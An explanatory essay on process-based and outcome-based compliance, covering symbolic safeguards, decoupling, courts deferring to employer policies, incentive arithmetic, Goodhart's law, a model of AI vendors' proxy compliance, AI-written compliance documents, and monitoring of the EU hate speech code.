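# Process-based and outcome-based compliance, and the incentive to build symbolic safeguards

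## Process rules, outcome rules and symbolic safeguards

Process-based and outcome-based compliance are two ways for a company to satisfy a law about risk. Under a process-based rule, the company must take certain steps, such as assessing a danger, writing a plan, keeping records or hiring an auditor, and the regulator checks whether it took them. Under an outcome-based rule, the regulator sets a measurable result, such as a ceiling on emissions, and lets the company decide how to meet it. Governments use both kinds of rule for factories, food, personal data, hiring and online platforms, and legislators must now choose between them for developers of the most capable AI models.

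A company can comply with either kind of rule without achieving the rule's purpose. It can meet a process-based rule with a symbolic safeguard, which is a policy, office, document or control that signals compliance but has little effect on the risk it is supposed to address. It can meet an outcome-based rule by gaming, which means improving the measured figure without improving what it represents.

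### Three ways to regulate a chemical plant

The regulator of a plant that handles toxic chemicals can order the owner to fit a particular filter. It can order the owner to study what might go wrong, write a safety plan and follow it. Or it can limit the plant's chimney emissions and let the owner decide how to meet the limit. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, call these technology-based, management-based and performance-based regulation. Technology-based regulation intervenes when the firm acts, management-based regulation intervenes when it plans, and performance-based regulation applies to the effects of its activity on others. Management-based regulation is another name for process-based regulation, and performance-based regulation is outcome-based.

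In the United States, chemical safety rules require firms to plan. After the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, American regulators looked for new ways to prevent chemical accidents. In 1992 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, adopted a rule on "process safety management". A firm must separately analyse each process that uses a listed chemical, rank the processes by factors such as the number of workers at risk and past incidents, and write operating procedures for normal running and emergencies. It must also certify the procedures every year and arrange a compliance audit every three years. The Environmental Protection Agency later added a similar rule to protect people outside the plant.

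Coglianese and Lazer argue that if regulating cost nothing, any of the three types of rule would work, because a government with perfect knowledge could write a perfect rule of each type. In practice, they argue, the choice depends on how similar the regulated firms are, both to each other and over time, and on how cheaply the regulator can measure the result or something that closely tracks it. If most plants run the same equipment and the equipment changes slowly, the regulator can find one good technology and prescribe it to all of them. If measurement is cheap, a limit on the result works even for firms that have little in common. Carbon dioxide emissions, for example, are cheap to measure because a regulator can calculate them from what goes into the plant, without a detector in the chimney.

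Chemical accidents are hard to prevent by prescribing equipment or by measuring outcomes. OSHA's rule covered more than 25,000 facilities, from pharmaceutical manufacturers to public wastewater works, so no single device would suit them all. Serious accidents are rare, and no laboratory test shows whether a site handles its chemicals safely. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules for such cases. The firm knows its own machinery better than any inspector will, and managers may take rules they wrote themselves more seriously. Coglianese and Lazer describe these benefits as potential, because they depend on whether the regulator can get the firm to plan with the public's interest in mind and then carry out the plan. They suspect that in most cases the firm has too little reason of its own to do either.

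### From documents to harm

A safety rule is meant to work in three stages. The first is documents, such as the hazard analysis, the plan and the inspection log. The second is outputs, the things the firm does, such as checking valves and training staff. The third is outcomes, the leaks and injuries that still happen. (Coglianese and Lazer use "output" for this last stage. The more common usage keeps "outcome" for the harm, so that "output measure" can mean a count of activity.) The process can fail after either of the first two stages. A plant may have an excellent plan that nobody follows, or it may check every valve on schedule and still leak from a pipe that nobody thought to list.

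A legislature can regulate any step between a firm's documents and its results. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act regulates almost entirely the documents. Firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must analyse that use, write a plan for reducing it and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but they need not carry it out. The theory is that firms required to analyse their chemical use will find worthwhile savings.

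The 1996 federal rules for meat and poultry apply at every stage, from planning to output. A processor must write a plan that maps its production, identifies the points where it can control contamination and sets a limit for each. It must then monitor those points, correct failures and keep records of this work. The Department of Agriculture also tests samples against limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, and these tests come close to measuring the outcome. Coglianese and Lazer explain that the tests would not be enough on their own, because the samples are few and meat sometimes has to ship before the laboratory reports. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the *Salmonella* limit exceeded the department's authority, because it partly measured bacteria already on the meat when it reached the plant. Outcome rules often have this problem, since a bad result may have causes outside the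 firm's control.

Most real regimes mix process and outcome rules in this way. A regime is called process-based or outcome-based according to which kind of rule it mainly relies on, and the most reliable way to tell is to look at what companies get punished for.

Enforcement can differ from what the statute provides, because inspectors check only what they can. The Food and Drug Administration's rule for fish processors covered both plans and practice. The agency's inspectors came once a year and looked at a single product line, and in about half of the visits that line was not running, so they reviewed the paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had staff at meat plants continuously, but they could judge only whether workers followed the plan, not whether the plan was any good.

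Outside auditors can add oversight, but Coglianese and Lazer point out that an auditor whom the firm picks and pays has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator has to watch the auditor as well as the firm. They also see a problem that more inspectors would not solve, because management-based rules rely on the firm knowing its own hazards better than the regulator does. The hazards that only the firm can see are the ones it can leave out of the plan with the least risk of detection. A firm that expects an honest analysis to lead to expensive repairs may treat the planning as a paperwork exercise.

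### Decoupling

Sociologists have a general explanation for why organisations' written policies differ from their practice. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that modern organisations have so many departments, policies and programmes of no demonstrable benefit because they adopt what the society around them regards as proper. Doing so brings legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the departments, policies and programmes work. For example, a firm without a safety department looks negligent, and a No Smoking sign protects a building's owner from the same charge even if nobody enforces it.

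These structures cause difficulty in daily work because general rules fit particular cases badly and rules from different sources conflict. A manager who checked closely whether staff followed every formal policy would mostly produce a public record of failure. Organisations avoid this by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure without making daily work follow it. Meyer and Rowan list some of the ways they do this. Managers delegate to professionals and avoid checking their work closely. Organisations make their goals vague and keep data on results out of sight. Hospitals, for example, treat patients but try to ignore cure rates. Inspection becomes ceremonial, and accrediting bodies and government agencies cooperate by often accepting credentials at face value.

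None of this requires anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan hold that the displays of good faith are "in no way fraudulent", and that staff often work hard behind the scenes to keep the organisation running. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse in the long run.

Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling in fields where outsiders find results hard to judge. A customer or a government can inspect a car and reject it, so a car maker's structure has to stay fairly close to its work. Nobody can test a school leaver in that way, and a school can survive for decades on the right certificates and job titles. But results that are hard to judge are also one of Coglianese and Lazer's two conditions for choosing a management-based rule. If both papers are right, governments will tend to require plans in the very fields where practice can most easily differ from the plan. Meyer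 and Rowan offer a theory with illustrations, many of them from schools and hospitals, but do not measure how often decoupling occurs.

### Courts that accept the symbol

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at the University of California, Berkeley, applied this theory to legal compliance, beginning with American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work, but neither it nor the related statutes explicitly required employers to set up any particular office or procedure. Employers responded to this vague duty by creating equal opportunity offices, anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, which showed attention to the law. Edelman called these symbolic structures, a term that describes what they signal and includes some that are also effective. A symbolic safeguard is a symbolic structure that is ineffective, such as a compliance office with no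 authority to change a hiring decision.

Edelman also claims that as such structures spread, personnel managers and lawyers come to see them as the normal way to comply, employers' lawyers put that view to judges, and judges begin to treat the existence of a policy as evidence that the employer did not discriminate. She called this legal endogeneity, because the organisations governed by the law partly shape its content. However, *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on her early articles, notes that courts can also reject the inference and hold the employer liable.

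In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the claim on 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found more than 51,000 relevant district and circuit court decisions in a legal database and sampled every fiftieth. Law students with at least 100 hours of training coded how each judge had treated 45 types of structure. A judge "deferred" if the judge used a structure as a sign of non-discrimination without asking whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was not. Cases in which the judge gave the structure even minimal scrutiny did not count as deference.

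Deference grew over the period. It appeared in 20 to 30 per cent of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35 per cent by 1999. In the circuit courts, which hear appeals, the researchers found it in no opinions before 1980 but in almost 30 per cent by the mid-1990s. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, then tested whether deference affected who won. With other features of the case held constant, each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it was associated with a fall of about two thirds in the odds that the employee would win anything. That was nearly as large as the fall of about 70 per cent for a structure that the judge had examined and found adequate. Judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

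*Leopold v. Baccarat*, a New York case from 2000, is an example of judicial deference. The employer's harassment policy told the employee to complain first to her immediate supervisor, who was the man she accused, and promised no protection against retaliation. The court acknowledged her criticisms but ruled for the employer, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do".

These figures do not establish causation, because a judge may decide for the employer on other grounds and mention the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern, which also holds when they compare opinions by the same judge and in rulings on employers' motions for summary judgment, where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee. The coders did not measure whether the policies worked, so the study shows how often judges failed to examine policies but not how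 many of the unexamined policies were ineffective. It does establish that, in a good share of cases, judges came to reward employers for having a procedure under a law that prescribed none. An employer who reads those opinions learns that a cheap policy may protect it about as well as an effective one.

### Offices that acquire real influence

An office created for show can come to have real effects. Its staff have a job title and a professional interest in the subject, and they may start programmes that management never planned. In a 1999 study, Edelman and Stephen Petterson reported that equal opportunity departments did not make workforces more diverse on their own, but that they expanded recruitment programmes for women and minorities, and that these programmes did increase diversity.

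*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) provides the broadest evidence. It draws on the yearly workforce reports that 708 private workplaces filed with the federal government between 1971 and 2002, and on a survey of when each workplace adopted which diversity measures. It compares each workplace with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between keen and reluctant employers. After an employer appointed full-time diversity staff, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by 11 per cent, a black woman by 13 per cent and a black man by 14 per cent. Diversity oversight committees brought similar or larger gains. Diversity training, the most popular measure that the government did not require, brought no significant gain for any of the three groups, and the odds for black women fell by 7 per cent.

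The gains were small in absolute terms. Diversity staff raised the share of black women among managers from about 1.4 to 1.6 per cent in the average workplace that appointed them. The federal reports also group nearly all managers together, so the new ones may have stayed in the lowest ranks. Comparing a workplace with its own past cannot rule out other causes, such as a new chief executive who wanted both to appoint a diversity officer and to promote more women that year. The estimates also average over the whole life of a measure, so they do not show whether any single office started out as merely symbolic and later gained real influence. The recruitment finding comes closest to showing such a change.

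Still, the findings of Kalev and colleagues are a reason not to dismiss all compliance offices. The arrangements that worked made a specific person or group responsible for monitoring the figures and pressing for change, and training had better results for white women in workplaces with such an arrangement. Outside pressure also seems to have helped. After a federal compliance review, in which officials examined an employer's record, the odds that a manager was a white woman and the odds that a manager was a black man each rose by about 8 per cent.

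## Why a firm may choose paperwork over risk reduction

Meyer and Rowan explained decoupling by an organisation's need for legitimacy, but cost is a simpler reason. A symbolic safeguard is usually cheaper than an effective one, so a firm that expects the same treatment from the regulator either way saves money by choosing the symbolic one. Simple arithmetic shows how large a penalty, or how accurate a test, would be needed to change the firm's choice.

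### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A company runs a service that could cause an accident costing the public €200m. A symbolic safeguard costs €1m a year and leaves a 10 per cent yearly chance of the accident. A real safeguard costs €6m a year and cuts the chance to 2 per cent. The real safeguard is worth the money for the public, because the extra €5m prevents €16m of expected losses each year. But the company considers only its own expected costs. It would pay €50m if the accident happened, so it treats a 10 per cent yearly chance of the accident as a cost of €5m a year.

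Suppose first that the regulator checks only documents. Each safeguard comes with a policy, a risk assessment and a named officer, so both pass inspection equally often. The symbolic safeguard therefore saves the company €5m a year. A higher fine for missing documents would not change the company's choice, because it has the documents either way.

Now suppose the company pays a penalty, F, whenever the accident happens. Its expected yearly cost in millions of euros is 1 + 0.10F with the symbolic safeguard and 6 + 0.02F with the real one. The real safeguard is cheaper only when 0.08F exceeds €5m, so F must exceed €62.5m. If investigators trace only half of such accidents to the company responsible, the threshold doubles to €125m. If the company can pay no more than €50m, no penalty is large enough to make the real safeguard cheaper, because for any official penalty of €50m or more the company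 expects to pay €6m in total with the symbolic safeguard and €7m with the real one.

A regulator can run an unannounced test without waiting for an accident. If it tests the company every year and fines it €20m for failing, the company will choose the real safeguard only if the test catches symbolic safeguards over 25 percentage points more often than it wrongly fails real ones. A test that catches 30 per cent of symbolic safeguards and fails 2 per cent of real ones is good enough, but one that catches 60 per cent and fails 40 per cent of real ones is not. If the regulator tests only some companies each year, even a perfect test with this fine has to reach more than one in four. Tests can also be combined with accident penalties. The company that can pay only €50m was €1m short of choosing the real safeguard, and a test that caught 6 per cent of symbolic safeguards and never failed a real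 one would close that gap.

Finally, suppose the regulator sets a target for recorded incidents and fines companies that miss it. Meeting the target with the real safeguard costs €6m. If the company can meet it for €2m by changing what its staff record as an incident, it saves €4m without reducing the danger. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to pass emissions tests. An outcome-based rule can therefore also produce symbolic compliance unless the regulator checks the recorded figure. If such checks expose one case of gaming in ten, the fine for gaming has to exceed €40m to deter it.

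### Effort moves to the measured task

In the example, checking documents leaves safety unchanged, but it could also make safety worse. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes a similar problem in employment, where an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. If the employer pays for the measured tasks, the worker puts more effort into them and less into the others. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Some teachers may also manipulate the measure. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

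Holmstrom and Milgrom analyze the case of a contractor who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and has no preference about how to divide it between speed and detail. Any bonus for punctuality shifts all the effort to speed, so the owner does best to pay a flat fee. More generally, the harder it is to measure the neglected tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured ones should be.

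A regulator that requires documents may likewise cause safety engineers to spend time on forms instead of machinery. But the flat-fee result does not fully apply here, because it depends on a contractor who does decent work unprompted. The company in the example would buy no safeguard at all if the regulator stopped all checks.

Under the same theory, paperwork helps when doing the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, because rewarding the first then encourages both. A hazard analysis works this way when the engineers who run the plant write it and discover which valve needs replacing, but not when a consultant fills in a template. Coglianese and Lazer's case for planning rules depends on the first kind of analysis being common.

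### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that monetary statistics stopped being reliable once central banks adopted them as targets. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", a wording that *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) credits to a 1997 article by Strathern.

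A measure can fail because a firm changes what counts as an incident, but Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, point out that it can also fail without anyone cheating. Any imperfect measure includes noise, so selecting the companies with the best scores partly selects for luck. This problem is serious when accidents are rare. In the invented example, 98 per cent of companies with real safeguards and 90 per cent of those with symbolic ones get through a year without an accident. If half of all companies have each kind, a clean year raises the probability that a company's safeguard is real from 50 to only 52 per cent. Ten clean years raise it to about 70 per cent.

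Manheim and Garrabrant describe three other mechanisms. A relationship that holds under ordinary conditions may fail at extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The regulator's own intervention may break the link between the measure and the goal. Or someone with different aims may exploit the measure, as in the possibly apocryphal story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones. Gaming by a regulated company is an example of this third mechanism.

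The damage from optimising a measure depends on how far the measure can diverge from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between measure and goal, and that the strong form is more likely when very large gaps are more common. Their proof assumes that the gap is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and still find a case in which a heavy tail of large gaps makes over-optimisation harmful. This suggests that a slightly inaccurate measure may be safer for a regulator than a precise one with a large loophole.

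### Penalties larger than the firm

Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100m might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and spend too little on running it safely, because it cannot lose more than it has.

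The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a company that took proper care owes nothing, than under strict liability, where it pays for any accident it causes. If a court treats the real safeguard in the example as proper care, the company's expected cost with that safeguard is just €6m. It will then choose the real safeguard if it has more than €50m to lose, compared with €62.5m under strict liability. But this gain disappears if the court cannot tell the two safeguards apart. If the court accepted the company's policy without examining it, as judges often did in Edelman and colleagues' study, the symbolic safeguard would be cheaper at any level of liability.

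Compulsory insurance has a similar weakness when the insurer cannot tell a real safeguard from a symbolic one. An insurer that can inspect the safeguard would charge about €20m a year to cover the €200m accident if the safeguard is symbolic and €4m if it is real, which makes the real one far cheaper overall. Without inspection, the insurer charges the same premium for both, so the company buys the symbolic one. The company may also take even less care than it would without insurance, since its own assets are no longer at stake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that in this situation it may be better to require companies to hold a minimum level of assets. However, that requirement shuts out small firms that could pay for their expected losses but not for the worst case.

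Shavell's 1986 paper also considers regulating safety directly. If a company must take the required steps before it starts operating, the effectiveness of regulation does not depend on the company's wealth. It is limited by how well the regulator can work out what those steps should be.

### A model of proxy compliance

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) combines several of these incentives in a model of the AI industry. In the paper, "proxy compliance" means that a company meets the visible requirement but reduces risk by less than would be best for society.

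The model has two players, a vendor that sells an AI system and a deployer that uses it. The regulator makes no choices, and fixed numbers represent its powers. The vendor first chooses how far to reduce the risk and how easy to make the system to audit. The deployer sees both choices, adopts the system if its auditability reaches a required minimum, and then decides how closely to monitor it. Harm either happens or does not, and the vendor pays a penalty if there is usable evidence. Evidence is more likely when the system is easier to audit and the deployer monitors it more closely.

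The vendor makes the system exactly as auditable as the minimum requires, because anything more would cost money and help the regulator to penalise it. Its effort to reduce risk depends on how much exposure to penalties remains. Here lock-in matters. A deployer that has built its work around one system finds it expensive to switch, so evidence of harm gives it little bargaining power and it has less reason to look for any. In simplified form, the equilibrium level of mitigation is:

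*mitigation = [penalty × (ordinary exposure + independent audit) + incident reporting + outcome-linked liability] ÷ cost of mitigation*

"Ordinary exposure" comes from the vendor's auditability and the deployer's monitoring. Mitigation stops rising once it has eliminated the risk. In Burnat and Davidson's example, a system has a 60 per cent chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing, and complete mitigation would be best for society.

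| Setting | Reduction in the chance of harm (percentage points) | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 23 | 37% |
| Low lock-in, no independent audit | 33 | 27% |
| Low lock-in, strong independent audit | 60 | 0% |

In the last setting, the audit alone eliminates the harm. Burnat and Davidson calculate that an audit term less than half as large would still eliminate it at any level of lock-in.

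Incident reporting gives the regulator evidence that does not come through the vendor, but a reporting duty adds little if its scope is narrow or follow-up is weak. Outcome-linked liability depends on the harm itself, so the vendor cannot reduce it by making the system harder to examine. Burnat and Davidson call audit rights the strongest single lever in the model, but add that the effect of these rights in practice depends on real independence and credible enforcement. A captured auditor or a purely ceremonial audit contributes almost nothing.

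The model covers a single round with one vendor, so it leaves out competition and reputation. It also assumes that everyone knows the level of risk in advance, which excludes the hazards visible only to the firm that Coglianese and Lazer emphasised. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge these limits and present their numbers as an illustration rather than an estimate.

Other assumptions affect the comparison between process and outcome rules more directly. The model partly assumes its result, because the deployer can see that the vendor has done little about the risk but still adopts the system if it is auditable enough. The model also assumes that the vendor can pay any penalty. Outcome-linked liability depends on actual harm rather than a reported figure, so the vendor has no equivalent of the €2m option of gaming the measure. The model adds all three remedies to the vendor's exposure in the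 same way. It therefore explains why a vendor might stop at the visible minimum, but it cannot establish whether real audits would work better than real liability.

### When AI writes the documents

The cost of producing compliance documents is falling. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) predict that AI systems will carry out many compliance tasks cheaply and with little supervision, such as testing other AI systems for weaknesses, filing transparency reports, training employees and corresponding with regulators. Some costs would remain, such as those of guarding a data centre, doing work that inherently needs human input, or waiting a compulsory six months before releasing a model. They make the "fairly modest" claim that AI will reduce the cost of compliance in some cases.

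They suggest that a law could take effect only once a tool exists that makes compliance cheap. In their sample wording, which concerns models that could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen, the tool would have to determine whether the law covers a model, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 per cent each and a price of at most $10,000 per evaluation. They also suggest that companies using approved tools properly might face fewer inspections or be presumed to have complied. A company that gave the tool misleading information would lose this protection.

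In the invented example, if AI takes €0.9m off the paperwork for both safeguards, the real one still costs €5m more, so cheaper documents alone do not change the choice. But they do change how much a regulator can learn from the file. A detailed hazard analysis used to be some evidence of effort because it was hard to write without studying the plant. It is weaker evidence if a company can generate an equally convincing one without doing that work.

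Job applications provide evidence of this effect. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that employers on Freelancer.com, an online labour market, were no longer willing to pay more for workers who sent customised applications once language models arrived. In a simulation in which written applications carried no information about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that cover letters became better tailored to the job after an AI writing tool was introduced. However, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 per cent, and employers turned to workers' past records instead.

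The analogy with regulation is imperfect because employers were free to ignore the letters, whereas a regulator may have to accept any document that meets the legal requirements. An inspector can also compare a safety plan with the plant itself, and a false statement may carry a penalty. But the same loss of information is likely where officials judge a company mainly by its file, as they often did with fish processors. Companies may also trust the generated text too much. Hodge (2026), in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*, reports that compliance teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine, although careless companies may be more likely both to skip checks and to be fined.

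AI could also make the real safeguard cheaper. Some of the tasks on O'Keefe and Frazier's list, such as searching a system for weaknesses, reduce risk directly when someone acts on the findings. If AI halved the cost of both safeguards, from €6m to €3m for the real one and from €1m to €0.5m for the symbolic one, the penalty needed to make the real one worthwhile would also halve, from €62.5m to €31.25m. The company that could pay only €50m would then choose the real safeguard.

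## The EU hate speech code and Germany's removal law

The European Union and Germany tried to get the same platforms to deal with online hate speech at about the same time, so their approaches can be compared. The EU used a voluntary code, while Germany used a law with fines of up to €50m.

The European Commission agreed the code with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube in May 2016. It covers public incitement to violence or hatred based on characteristics such as race, religion or ethnic origin, which is already a crime in the EU. The Council of the European Union's *Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2016) summarises the central promise as reviewing most valid notices in less than 24 hours and removing the content "if necessary". The companies would judge each post against their own rules first and against national law only where they had to. According to the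 European Commission's *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*, eight more services joined between 2018 and 2022, including Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. The code had no legal force, so a company that broke its promise risked only a poor score in a public report.

### How a monitoring round works

The scores come from tests that the Commission has run with outside organisations, most of them charities that specialise in hate speech. For about six weeks, these organisations look for posts that they consider illegal under national law and report them to the platforms. Michalon (2025) describes the sequence in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*. An organisation first reports a post with the ordinary button for users. If the platform ignores the notice, the organisation reports the post again through a direct channel that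 the platform reserves for selected groups, known as "trusted flaggers". The organisation sends the Commission a record of how quickly the platform assessed the notice, whether it removed the post and whether it replied.

Twelve organisations took part in the first round and 36 in the seventh. The companies agreed the method with the Commission, member states and the monitoring organisations in October 2016.

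| Round | When the notices were sent | Notices | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late 2016 | 600 | 40% | 28% |
| 2 | Spring 2017 | 2,575 | 51% | 59% |
| 3 | Late 2017 | 2,982 | 81% | 70% |
| 4 | Late 2018 | 4,392 | 89% | 71.7% |
| 5 | November–December 2019 | 4,364 | 90.4% | 71% |
| 6 | March–April 2021 | 4,543 | 81% | 62.5% |
| 7 | March–May 2022 | 3,634 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

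The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019) credits the code with contributing to the quick progress of the first four monitoring rounds. That may be right, but the rounds have no comparison group, and the companies had another reason to speed up their reviews. Germany published a draft of its removal law in March 2017 and passed it in June. The biggest jump in review speed came in the third round, a few weeks before the German fines could apply. Both schemes mainly targeted Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, so the monitoring data cannot separate the code's effect from that of the coming law.

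The European Commission's factsheets for the last three rounds, *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2020) and its 2021 and 2022 editions, report that the share of notices reviewed within a day fell after 2019, by 26 percentage points in two rounds. Every company was still "on target" because the target remained a bare majority, which Twitter met in 2022 with 54.3 per cent. The threshold was set when the platforms were below it and stayed the same after they had nearly doubled it, so a company could get much worse and still meet its commitment.

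### A target for speed

The 24-hour target applies to reviewing a notice, whatever the platform then decides. A company that reviewed every notice within an hour and rejected them all would meet it. INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* describes something similar in tests run by digiQ, a Slovak organisation. TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess a notice but left nearly 80 per cent of the content up. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess notices sent through the mechanism open to ordinary users. When expert organisations used their special channels, platforms removed over 85 per cent of the illegal content.

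The informal standard for removal was 70 to 80 per cent, a rate the Commission called satisfactory in a 2020 question-and-answer document, which EUbusiness' *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2019) reprints in an updated version. The Commission did not want 100 per cent, because some reported posts are legal. Removal rates in the last two rounds fell below this range, but the companies had never promised to reach it, and they disputed some of the cases. In 2022 Facebook disagreed with the reporting organisation about 15.5 per cent of the posts reported to it, and Instagram about 16.4 per cent.

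The averages also combine reports that platforms treated very differently. In 2018 platforms removed posts reported through trusted channels 4.8 percentage points more often than posts reported by apparently ordinary users. The gap was 16.2 points in 2019 and 25.4 points in 2022. The higher removal rate for trusted channels is more striking because organisations often used them for posts that a platform had already left up after a first notice. An ordinary user should therefore expect a lower removal rate than the headline average. Severity had some effect, but less than one might hope. Platforms removed 83.5 per cent of reported posts that called for murder or violence against a group in late 2019, and 69.6 per cent in 2022.

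Language made a large difference in some tests. Michalon cites a project in which platforms assessed 98 per cent of notices from Estonia and Slovakia but 2 per cent of those from Romania. The samples ranged from 48 to 122 posts per country.

All of these figures are output measures. They describe how platforms handled a few thousand reported posts, not how much hate speech users saw. A post that a platform deletes within an hour of a notice may already have been online for a month and reached a million people. A platform could also reduce what users see by ranking hateful posts lower, and its score would not change. The monitoring rounds are also a narrow measure of the companies' work, because they test only the response to a notice. In the first quarter of 2019, Facebook removed 4 million pieces of content worldwide under its hate speech rules, and automated systems flagged about 65 per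 cent of that content.

The Commission's 2019 assessment cites one figure that comes closer to measuring the outcome. The research network VOX-Pol followed about 175 prolific "haters" on Twitter in several member states and found that their hateful tweets fell from 60,000 in 2016 to 7,400. However, a group chosen because it was unusually active will tend to post less later, even if platforms do nothing. Some of the 175 may also have opened new accounts or moved to another service. The drop could therefore reflect either a large improvement or a small one.

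When the European Commission approved a revised code in January 2025, it encouraged the companies to fill this gap. *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (European Commission, 2025) lists data they could add to their reports, including how many people illegal posts reach before removal and the role of recommendation algorithms. Reporting these data is optional, and the monitored commitment is still to review at least half of notices within 24 hours.

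### The first round under the revised code

The revised code is part of the framework of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on online platforms, and auditors use it as a benchmark when they examine the largest platforms. Its first monitoring round ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025, and the Commission published the results in April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) reports that 41 organisations from 24 countries sent 3,356 notices. The platforms reviewed 57.7 per cent of the notices within 24 hours and removed 60.6 per cent of the reported content.

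According to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), the method changed too much for the 57.7 per cent to be comparable with the 64.4 per cent of 2022. The lower figure therefore does not show that the platforms have slowed down further.

One difficulty is deciding which notices count. All the platforms in the test except X (formerly Twitter) classed a significant share of the cases as disputed or as errors. The Commission attributes many of the errors to organisations that used the wrong reporting channel. The *Q2 Digest Bulletin* (2026) of the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), which coordinated the round, reports that the Commission excluded both the disputed cases and the errors from its results. INACH has published its members' own figures, which include them.

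TikTok's figures show how much this can matter. The Commission's factsheet lists 241 of the 362 notices TikTok received as valid, which excludes a third of them. According to the Commission, TikTok reviewed 90.1 per cent of notices from ordinary channels within 24 hours and removed 67.7 per cent of the posts. INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) gives 76.9 and 61.6 per cent. For posts reported through special channels, the Commission gives a removal rate of 83.8 per cent and INACH gives 66.7 per cent. The exclusions may not explain the whole difference, because INACH's sample covers only its own partners and was still missing data from two of them.

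INACH's figures for the five platforms that received notices are as follows.

| Platform | Removed, ordinary notices | Removed, trusted channel | Responded within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 60% | 36% | 72% |
| Instagram | 39% | 17% | 82% |
| TikTok | 62% | 67% | 77% |
| X | 53% | 53% | 55% |
| YouTube | 27% | no data | 20% |

Instagram was the fastest to respond and among the least likely to remove reported posts. YouTube probably assessed notices faster than its figures suggest, because INACH counted a notice as assessed only if the platform responded, and YouTube left 74 per cent unanswered. Facebook and Instagram removed less through the trusted channel than through the ordinary one, the reverse of the earlier pattern, possibly because organisations keep the trusted channel for posts the platform has already declined to remove.

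A removal may also be only partial. Organisations in Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands found posts that X had blocked in their country but left visible elsewhere. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, often limited a post's visibility instead of deleting it. The organisations in Malta reported that platforms removed no text or video in Maltese, even when the organisations supplied a translation.

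Excluding wrongly addressed notices from a platform's score is fair if the purpose is to check whether the company kept a promise about valid notices. But a user who picks the wrong form still sees the same post, and the platform is partly responsible for a confusing form. INACH's members described most reporting tools as complex and opaque. A company that may contest individual test results also has some influence over its own score, and the published totals are hard to interpret without knowing how each contested case ended. The factsheet records 13 disputed notices for TikTok, four of which the parties resolved while the data were being compiled.

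### Scores inside and outside the test window

A mystery-shopper test works only if the company does not know it is being tested. The Commission told the companies the broader period of a round but not its exact dates, and an official defended this to Michalon as a matter of transparency. Staff of several organisations also pointed out that a platform can quickly tell that a test has begun from unusual patterns in the notices it receives. One participant told Michalon that during the tests nobody in the relevant departments in Dublin "takes sick leave or goes on holidays". The organisations themselves had limited confidence that the reports represented everyday practice, rating them on this at an average of 2.70 out of 5 in 2019 and 2.74 in 2022.

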